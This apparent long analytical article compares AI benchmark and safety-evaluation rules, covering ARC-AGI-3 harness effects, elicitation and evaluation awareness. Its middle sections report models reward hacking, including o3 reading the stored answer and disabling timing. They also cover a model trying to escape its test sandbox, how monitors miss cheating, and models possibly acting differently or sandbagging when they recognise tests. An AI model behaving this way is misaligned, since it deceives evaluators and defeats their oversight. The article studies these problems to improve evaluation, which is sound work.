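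The foundation could not avoid these choices by writing less software. Even leaving out all history would be a choice, and it would make nearly every game impossible, because a model that sees one frame at a time can't know what its last action changed. The Standard harness is minimal in that it gives the model little help, but it still determines what the model has to be good at.

The Provider Adapter replaces some of the foundation's choices with the company's. That brings the test closer to how people use the model, but each company designs its own features, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% come from different memory systems as well as different models. A customer choosing between the two products may not care about this difference, because the memory comes with the product, but a researcher can't conclude much from the 2.5-point gap about which network reasons better.

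### Comparing scores across harnesses

After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that The Next Web, which published the article, did so too. But Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement over Sol in a few months. Of the 92.1-point gap that was widely reported, 54.9 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness and effort level.

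Subtracting a fixed amount from every adapter score would not correct for this, because the adapter raised Argon's score by 47.7 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 29.7 and Fable 5.2's by 16.5. The amounts differ partly because no model can score more than 100%, which left Fable 5.2 at most 18.8 points to gain. They probably also reflect how well each model takes notes and how much its company's features help.

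The ranking also changes. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads, GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Argon is well behind both. With the companies' own features, GPT-6.2 Astra leads, and Fable 5.2 and Argon are almost level. Official scores can therefore support either the claim that Anthropic has the best model on ARC-AGI-3 or the claim that OpenAI does.

The sets of games also differ in difficulty, which makes scores harder to compare. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, and Sol's results in the official harness fit this, with 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But the foundation now says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so systems should be expected to score higher on the latter. When it verifies an outside submission, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two scores. Both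 claims about difficulty may have been based on the results available at the time, but a reader can't confidently convert a public score into a semi-private one.

To separate the model from its memory features, an organiser could give every model the same memory, with code that anyone can read. A searchable log of past moves, like the one in *PRO-LONG*, is a natural candidate. Strands Agents cites a finding from that research that such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. Even a shared log would suit some models better than others, since companies train their models to work with their own systems. But the differences would at least be visible, and a model would no longer score lower for failing to copy its thoughts into its reply.

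### Where the model ends

Chollet's distinction between general settings and software made for the benchmark resembles the one MineRL's organisers drew between a curiosity bonus and a bonus for approaching trees. Retained reasoning would work unchanged in the cooking game imagined earlier, but a prompt about clicking on button-like shapes would not. As in MineRL, this distinction seems the right way to identify hand-engineering, and it is better than banning everything outside the network's weights, which would also rule out the Standard harness.

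The distinction is harder to enforce than it was in MineRL, where the organisers could read an entrant's code. The foundation can inspect only what happens on its own side of the API. In practice, it treats whatever the company puts behind the API as part of the model, unless it has reason to suspect special preparation.

*ARC-AGI-3* expects good ideas from harnesses to become part of what companies provide through their APIs over time. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Outside researchers first added this to GPT-3 through prompts, and OpenAI later made it part of the model itself by training o1 to reason this way. Retained reasoning and compaction have only partly made this move, because companies supply them but developers have to switch them on. If a company made them automatic, the Standard harness might include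 them without any change to the foundation's code, and the model's score could rise by 30 points.

The rule therefore gives companies a reason to move software to their own side of the API. Some of that software will be general and will benefit customers. The foundation tries to guard against software built for the test by testing commercial APIs only from companies with gross revenue of more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers will push these companies towards systems that work for many purposes. It also signs agreements with them and reserves the right to remove results if it finds that somebody has targeted the test.

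However, customer pressure does little to prevent small amounts of special preparation. A company could add a few sentences about exploring grid games to the hidden instructions its system uses to summarise long conversations. Few customers would notice a difference in their work, and those sentences would count as part of the model on the leaderboard.

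## When the entrant is an AI that writes its own code

The rules described so far assume that people write a system before testing it. Many of the ARC-AGI-3 agents of 2026 are coding agents, language models that write and run programs while they play. A coding agent may start a game with no code for it and finish with several hundred lines that are useless in any other game. The same lines would clearly count as hand-engineering if a person had written them in advance.

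An agent that can run code may also be able to reach the answers or the scoring program. Some agents then use them, although nobody programmed them to.

### The 269 programs of Claude Opus 5

In August 2026, the developer Jeremy Berman posted a run of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists two earlier entries by Berman for the ARC grid puzzles, one that used a language model to evolve Python programs and one that evolved written instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 setup was much simpler. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that the model had a standard Claude Code environment (Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software), a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. The prompt did not ask for any particular kind of program.

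Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the 25 public games and cleared 24 of them in a single pass. It wrote 269 programs with about 12,700 lines of code, or roughly 500 lines per game. These included a parser for every game, to turn the grid of colours into data a program can use, as well as search functions for 23 games and working simulators for nine. After each game it discarded everything and started again. The run cost $540. According to the article, writing code may have made it cheaper, because a program can run thousands of times once the model has written it.

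The article attributes the whole rise from the official 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), to letting the model use a computer. That can't be right as it stands, because the official score comes from the hidden semi-private games. Using a computer also doesn't guarantee a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.7% in the same setup, with about three times as many actions, and the coding agents on ARC Prize's community leaderboard range from 19.8% to 100% on the public games.

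When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model also wrote its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, one to handle moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on screen.

### Who knew the task, and when

If Opus 5 worked out the rules by playing, its programs record what it learned and are not hand-engineered. In Chollet's terms, the programs are acquired skill, and the priors are the model and the few files Berman supplied.

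This makes the content of the code a poor guide to whether a person engineered the solution. A MineRL reviewer who found a rule about pickaxes could assume a person had written it, because agents at the time couldn't program. Now that agents can, a reviewer who finds a maze solver has to find out who knew about the task and when they learned of it.

When the code was written matters more than whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose a team lets a model play a game for a week, keeps the programs it writes and loads them into the agent before the test. No person has written code about the game, but the agent no longer has to discover how it works. The software company Agno openly did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without earlier notes, Sol scored 96.15% on the public games, using 9,422 actions. In three "warm" runs, which reused what it had learned, it scored 100%, 94.81% and 100%,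 with 16% to 24% fewer actions. The warm scores therefore don't show how quickly Sol learns a new game.

Agno also passed Sol's notes to other models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored up to 96.42% with the notes, but the scoreboard has no run of that model without them, so we can't tell how much they helped.

| Material about the particular game | Author | When the author first met the game |
|---|---|---|
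| X3's decision tree for Minecraft | The team | Before the test |
| Notes in Agno's warm runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | In earlier runs of the same games |
| Programs in Berman's run | Claude Opus 5 | During the test, or possibly in training |

The last entry is uncertain because the games were public. ARC Prize had published them in March, four months before it tested Opus 5, and people had been posting agents and results for them ever since. This weakens 凤凰网's argument that the model could not have known the answers because each game has newly invented rules. Berman's sandbox had no internet access, which stops a model from looking up a solution during the game but doesn't remove anything it learned in training.

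An independent reuse of Berman's code gives a little more evidence. Kai (2026), the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, describes it in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, a post that Miessler reviewed. Kai first ran the original setup on three games and won two. Another agent, which had not seen Berman's prompt, then wrote a new one from Miessler's general working instructions. With this prompt, the same model won 18 of the 25 games, and a one-hour time limit cut off the other seven. So Berman's exact wording probably contained no crucial knowledge of the games.

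The files from those runs also suggest that the agents were working out the games rather than remembering solutions. One file still contained the agent's first, wrong guess about the game. Another agent planned its 21st move as an experiment to decide between two theories about an enemy. An agent that remembered the solution would have had little reason to guess or experiment. Still, Kai concedes that only tests on games newer than the model's training data could rule out memory.

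Organisers can largely tell whether an AI or its developer wrote the programs for a game by keeping the game hidden until the test, without reading the programs. Frieder could not change the Kaggle entry once it had started on the hidden games, so the AI must have written the rules and scripts it saved about them during the test, unless a game had leaked.

People can also tell an agent how to approach a kind of game and let the model work out each game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has the model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the recorded moves and use it to plan. Schema contains no rules for any particular game, but its procedure suits small games with fixed rules, so it probably counts as what ARC Prize calls domain-specific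 preparation. Berman, by contrast, let Opus 5 choose its own method, and it wrote a simulator in about a third of the games.

Schema scored 98.98%, but this doesn't show that the extra guidance helped. The two systems used different models, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the higher score. Berman's 99.3%, from two attempts per game, is the closer comparison.

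Code execution also raises the question of whether the comparison with people is fair. ARC Prize describes scores with code execution as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. An agent can also try a thousand moves in its own simulator without lowering its RHAE. This makes the conditions unequal, but it is not hand-engineering. Banning code would not stop agents from writing down rules for a particular game. Even without code execution, Astra kept notes such as "rotate=(49,18)", which records where to click to turn a piece.

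### Answers within the agent's reach

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives agents software and research tasks, most of which it scores automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that got high scores by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring code or the test setup instead of doing the task.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already calculated the correct result to compare with o3's. o3's code found that stored result and returned it instead of computing its own. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time.

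The answer was available because the scoring program and the agent's code ran in the same place. Benchmarks that ask an agent to repair an old bug in a real software project can leak the answer in a similar way if the agent's copy of the project's history includes the later fix. An agent that finds the fix can copy it and pass every test.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its large suite of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software around the model.

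The closest thing to MineRL's written ban is an instruction in the prompt. METR tested several such instructions, with 20 runs each, on a task where o3 often cheated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had likely intended. A difference of three runs out of 20 could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the instruction backfired, but the instruction plainly didn't work. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for good scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

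Newer models have not consistently behaved better. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In Berman's runs, Sol also tried to get out of its test environment in 7 of 25 sessions, while Opus 5 never did. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This can't be compared with o3's 0.7%, which is a share of all runs, including failures. The share of successes is more useful for interpreting a benchmark score. If the 16% rate applied to a benchmark that did not check for cheating, about one in six passes would be invalid.

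### Tests that an honest agent should fail

It is often hard to tell from a good score whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing existing coding tasks so that an agent can pass only by violating the written specification.

One version changes the expected result of a single test. If the specification implies that a function should turn 2 into 4, the altered test requires 5. The other adds a contradictory copy of a test, so that the function must return both 4 and 5 when given 2. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 make these changes automatically. An agent that follows the specification fails in both versions, so the pass rate measures how often agents break it, without anyone having to judge transcripts.

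The contradictory version is the cleaner of the two. In the other, an agent might take the test to be a late correction of the specification and write a special case for it in good faith. It would still have broken the instructions, but we would hardly call it deceitful. No ordinary function can satisfy two contradictory tests, so an agent that passes both has presumably tampered with something. (o3 found one way of doing this in METR's tasks, by changing what "equal" meant to the scoring program.)

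These tasks work best for comparing models, or two versions of the same instructions. They don't measure how many passes on a normal benchmark are dishonest. An agent may be much more inclined to cheat when every honest attempt fails, while on an ordinary task it may just solve the problem.

### How much cheating reviewers find

On ordinary tasks, someone has to check what the agent did. METR chose which o3 runs to read in two ways. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores. That doesn't work on HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another model read the transcripts and flag possible cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, and staff checked the flagged runs by hand.

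False alarms are hard to avoid when cheating is rare. Suppose 7 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, and the monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of honest runs. The reviewers will then have to read about 57 runs, of which about 50 are honest.

Missed cases are the greater worry for a benchmark. METR tried the monitor and the score check on the same set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the two methods found five cases of reward hacking, of which the monitor missed one and the score check missed two.

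At a rough guess, about one case escaped both the monitor and the score check. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check found. If it catches two thirds of all cases, its four finds imply about six in total, one more than the five that the two methods found together. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because both methods are likely to miss subtle cases.

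A model's private reasoning can help reviewers, if the company is willing to share it. METR wrote a classifier that OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The suspicious cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. But ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier misses. If 5% of the remaining queries involved cheating, a random sample of ten would include none of those queries about 60% of the time.

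Reviewers also have to decide whether accidental violations count. In one METR task, the agent may use only a few operations from a programming library. Models often used forbidden ones, and the scoring program didn't always detect it. METR left this task out of its list of reward hacking because the models might have forgotten the instruction. That makes sense in a study of whether models cheat on purpose, but a competition organiser could reject the run without knowing whether the violation was deliberate, as MineRL's organisers would have done with a forbidden edge detector.

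Transcript review can also help show who knew the task. For its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' replays and reasoning with it. An organiser could use the same material to look for an agent that acts on a rule before the game has given any sign of it.

### Three scores from the same runs

Once reviewers have found the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 difficult tasks, 6 of them by cheating. Counting those six as failures gives it 20%, counting them as successes gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 4 of 14, or 29%. If the loopholes had been closed, the agent might have solved none, some or all of the six honestly, so its true score could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

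METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large this uncertainty can get. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

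Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR usually counts cheating as failure. This avoids rewarding cheating, as a competition must, but it can understate what the model can do. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Removing the loophole

Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. Thaman (2026) tested this idea in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The multi-step tasks contain realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a check, guessing the answer from nearby data or altering a function used in scoring. At least one model took none of them. Making the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved the tasks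 correctly about as often as before, so the protection doesn't seem to have hindered honest work.

When the benchmark is a game, the organiser can run the game and its scoring on a separate machine and let the agent send only moves. In Kai's runs, the sandbox could contact only the model and the game server, and a checking program that came with Berman's code passed all 48 sessions. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so an outsider with the recorded moves can also replay them in a clean copy and see whether they win. A replay can reveal a forged score, but not whether the agent knew the game beforehand.

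METR would also rather fix the scoring function than train models against a cheating detector, since a model trained that way may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. But each fix changes the test slightly, so an organiser would have to rerun older models, including any that passed without cheating, to keep its ranking consistent.

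## What these rules imply for tests of dangerous capabilities and safe behaviour

Competition organisers restrict outside help because it can make a system look more capable than it is. But a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to find out whether somebody could use a model to, say, break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. That person can write expert prompts, connect tools, build a harness and, if they have the model's weights, train it further. An evaluator who forbids such help will underestimate what the person could do with the model.

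Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show the most it can do. It includes much of what MineRL's organisers banned as hand-engineering.

### One model on both sides of a danger threshold

Suppose a company has 100 hacking tasks and requires extra safeguards before releasing a model that solves 80% of them. Its new model solves 60% with a minimal harness and 95% with a strong one.

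In a contest about generality, 60% might well be the fairer score. For the release decision, the company should use the 95%, as long as an attacker could build or obtain a similar harness. Running 1,000 tasks with the minimal harness instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to about 3, but the score would still be 35 points too low.

The 95% could also be misleading if the harness's builders worked from the same 100 tasks and wrote some of the solutions into it. The company can check this with new tasks of similar difficulty. If the model scores 93% on those, the concern stands, but if it scores 65%, the harness probably contained answers.

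The harness may also contain knowledge that the attacker wouldn't have. If a specialist planned each attack and the model only typed the commands, the score measures what a specialist can do with the model, and the specialist may not have needed its help. The company running the test therefore has to decide which attacker it is worried about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has separate thresholds for different attackers. One covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that want to develop new ones. An expert's prompts clearly belong in a test of the second threshold. They belong in a test of the first only if a novice could get them, for example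 because somebody has posted them online.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If the company relies on the 60% and attackers can reach 95%, it releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. If it relies on an inflated 95%, it delays a useful product or adds unnecessary safeguards. Most evaluators would rather make the second mistake, within reason.

### What evaluators ask for

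METR's (2024) guidelines for elicitation set out one of the more detailed procedures. The evaluator should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and should give it the best available harness (METR calls this a scaffold). If the model or harness has several versions, the evaluator should use the one that performs best. Singh and colleagues criticised companies for publishing only their best result on Chatbot Arena, but choosing the best version is right in a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would choose it too.

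METR then has evaluators read the failed runs to find out why each one failed. Some failures are "spurious", meaning they are easy to fix and reveal little about the model's underlying ability. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would probably remove. The evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce such weaknesses on practice tasks, but they count any that remain in the final test as failures.

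An intermediate category covers fixes that would help on one task but hurt on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

Counting a refusal as a success can change the decision. Suppose the model solves 60 of the 100 hacking tasks, refuses 20, and attempts but fails the other 20. Counting the refusals as successes gives 80%, which reaches the threshold. But the model might have failed some of the tasks it refused if it had tried them. If it solved them at the same rate as the tasks it attempted, it would solve 15 more and score 75%. Training out the refusals and rerunning the tasks is therefore better when the evaluator has the access to do it.

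Some of METR's safeguards resemble competition rules. In an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) suggests using public tasks for elicitation and non-public ones for the final score. Other safeguards guard against scores that are too low rather than too high. Under the elicitation guidelines, evaluators should not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score. They also need specific evidence that a model memorised a task before they exclude a high score on it. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet fully tested.

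The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses elicitation, or drawing out a model's capabilities, to estimate what attackers with different skills and computing resources could do. Its checklist for these experiments, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, covers baselines, pilot studies, leaks between practice and test data, and prompting techniques. Researchers also report attempts that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

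In the EU, makers of general-purpose models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code's safety chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include more computation at test time, tools, harnesses, fine-tuning and prompts.

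Somebody has to interpret "state-of-the-art", like the word "heavily" in MineRL's 2019 ban on domain knowledge. A fixed procedure would be easier to enforce but would soon be out of date. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

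### How much elicitation adds

The simplest form of elicitation is to let a model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of its narrow hacking tasks, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens.

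This seems to be recent. AISI writes that extra budget used to make little difference in such tests, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. An evaluator who found a small budget sufficient for older models could therefore badly underestimate newer ones. Measured progress is also faster with a larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

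*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares how six models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored on five other benchmarks at the compute budgets evaluators normally use and at much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
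| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

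The procedure also favoured the models. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a run counted as solved if any was right. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but somebody with a written recipe for a pathogen does not. An evaluator should probably allow feedback in the hacking test and be much more careful with it in the biology test.

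Changing the harness has less predictable effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One harness was a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model make a plan before acting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software defect, and the gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, so Opus's gap may not come entirely from how the harnesses organised the work.

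Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results went against this. There isn't good evidence that evaluators can stop worrying about elicitation as models improve.

Sometimes a more elaborate harness makes no measurable difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial coding harnesses with METR's own simpler ones. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5% of samples with GPT-5. METR also gave Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, although some used up to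 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. For an attacker on a small budget, the cost of those extra tokens could matter more than the difference in success rate.

A harness probably helps a lot when it removes an obstacle the model can't get around. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ so much because only one setup preserved the context the model had built up. METR's simple harnesses already let a model run commands, see the results and continue, so Claude Code had less to add. But evaluators can't tell in advance which obstacles matter for a new model, so they still have to try several harnesses and report which ones they tried. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only one test configuration.

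More effort can also inflate a score by giving agents more chances to exploit the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to keep checking for reward hacking however strong the harness is.

### Training a model to pass a safety test

Tests of safe behaviour measure what a model tends to do, for example whether it lies to users or sabotages a task. As in a competition, the developer wants a good score on these tests and could get one by preparing for them.

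Suppose a public test contains 200 scenarios in which an agent finds embarrassing emails and could use them for blackmail. The developer trains the model on these scenarios until it behaves well in 99% of them. The model may have learned not to threaten people, or only not to use emails about affairs. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the model might still use a medical record to blackmail somebody.

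A ban on all preparation would make no sense, because developers are supposed to train their models to behave well. Under MineRL's distinction between general and specific knowledge, training a model to be honest across many ordinary situations is like adding a curiosity bonus, while training it on the test's own scenarios is like adding a bonus for approaching trees. Training on generated scenarios that resemble the test's is harder to classify. A million new blackmail scenarios might really teach a model not to blackmail people, but the blackmail test would then provide very little evidence about how the model behaves in other situations.

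System prompts need similar treatment. If a developer adds a paragraph about honesty to the product's permanent system prompt, the evaluator should include it in the test. If customers can remove it, the evaluator should also test the model without it. Adding such a paragraph only for the test is cheating.

A developer could also raise a safety score by choosing a favourable question format. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with more than 60,000 scored answers. In a related experiment, switching the same questions between multiple choice and free text changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. On questions about sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points higher in free text. The two formats were scored differently, so the gap doesn't show that the models behaved better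 in free text, but a developer who picked the format after seeing the scores could still report the higher one.

Two of the three harnesses in the main experiment changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third split each question among several workers, usually dropping the multiple-choice options, and lowered the average by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 16.8 points lower on sycophancy and Llama 4 scoring 18.8 points higher. The most useful rule would therefore fix the format and scoring in advance and require testing in the configurations that customers will use.

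Held-out scenarios can catch a model that has learned only the public ones. If a model behaves well in 99% of public scenarios but only 80% of equally difficult hidden ones, there was a problem with its training. But running the hidden scenarios through a company's servers gives the company a copy, as with ARC's semi-private games. Results from repeated tests also leak information, so evaluators have to replace the scenarios regularly.

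A rule against training on the test would also help with the hidden scenarios, but only someone who can search the training data can enforce it. A less demanding option is disclosure, where a developer could state whether it trained on similar scenarios, whether it used the test to choose between versions of the model, and how many versions it tested. This doesn't stop anyone from preparing for the test, but it lets readers give less weight to a score that the developer optimised for directly.

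### When the model can recognise a test

Hidden scenarios help only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use might be careful only during tests, even if it has never seen the particular scenario.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, including conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or was meant to measure performance. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6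 the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

The researchers had to elicit this ability too. They started with 20 questions and selected up to five that worked best for each model, because a fixed set understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had written the real conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's conversations looked the most natural to every judge, so a careless choice of conversations could change the ranking.

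An invented example shows how much recognition could distort a safety score. Suppose a model correctly recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real interactions for tests. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. In the test, it misbehaves in

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

of cases, while in real use it misbehaves in

$$0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 8.2\%$$

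The true rate is almost three times the measured one, and testing on new hidden scenarios won't reveal the gap if the model recognises them as often as the old ones. The problem resembles domain-specific overfitting in ARC-AGI-3.

Li and colleagues did not show that models change their behaviour in this way. They asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They treat their results as an upper bound for this reason, although the bound fails if a model deliberately answers wrongly. Researchers can avoid asking by examining a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds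 of prompt, but the classifier may be picking up on formatting, and a model may never use the information.

There is some evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. This may be because much of a model's training takes place in artificial settings that resemble tests. If so, more safety training in such settings could make safety tests less reliable.

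Recognising a test can lower a model's score as well as raise it. A model might behave recklessly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats safety benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds. That is a sensible default for tests of good behaviour, but a capability score can be too low if the model recognises the test and sandbags.

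Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations, tools and files. They can also measure how easily models recognise each test as a test, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting this next to the safety score. Good behaviour in a test that a model can't distinguish from real use is much better evidence of safety than good behaviour in an obvious test.

### Which competition rules carry over

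Most competition rules have a counterpart in these tests, but the counterpart for dangerous capabilities often differs from the one for safe behaviour.

| Competition rule | Test of dangerous capabilities | Test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No hand-written knowledge of the task | Allow whatever the assumed attacker could supply | Allow general safety training, but ban training on the test's scenarios |
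| Hidden test | Keep | Keep, and make it resemble real use |
| Compute cap | Use budgets the attacker could afford, and report how the score changes | Use the settings of the released product |
| Minimal harness | Use the strongest available harness | Use the harnesses customers will use |
| Organisers retrain the entry | Let outsiders fine-tune the finished model | Let outsiders inspect the training data |

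The retraining rule is the hardest to apply to safety tests. MineRL's organisers could retrain entrants' systems themselves, but no outside evaluator can afford to retrain a leading commercial model. The developer controls the weights, the data and most of the relevant computing power, so outsiders often have to rely on what it tells them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it based its conclusion partly on OpenAI's assertions about training pressures and elicitation.

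Developers have good reasons to do much of the elicitation themselves, since they know their models and can fine-tune them. But they also have a commercial reason to stop while the score is below the threshold. METR's procedure partly limits this by letting a third party read the failed runs and check whether the failures were real. METR also warns that developers may be tempted to replace a test after a model crosses the threshold, and to design the new one so that the model passes. It wants independent experts to examine such changes.

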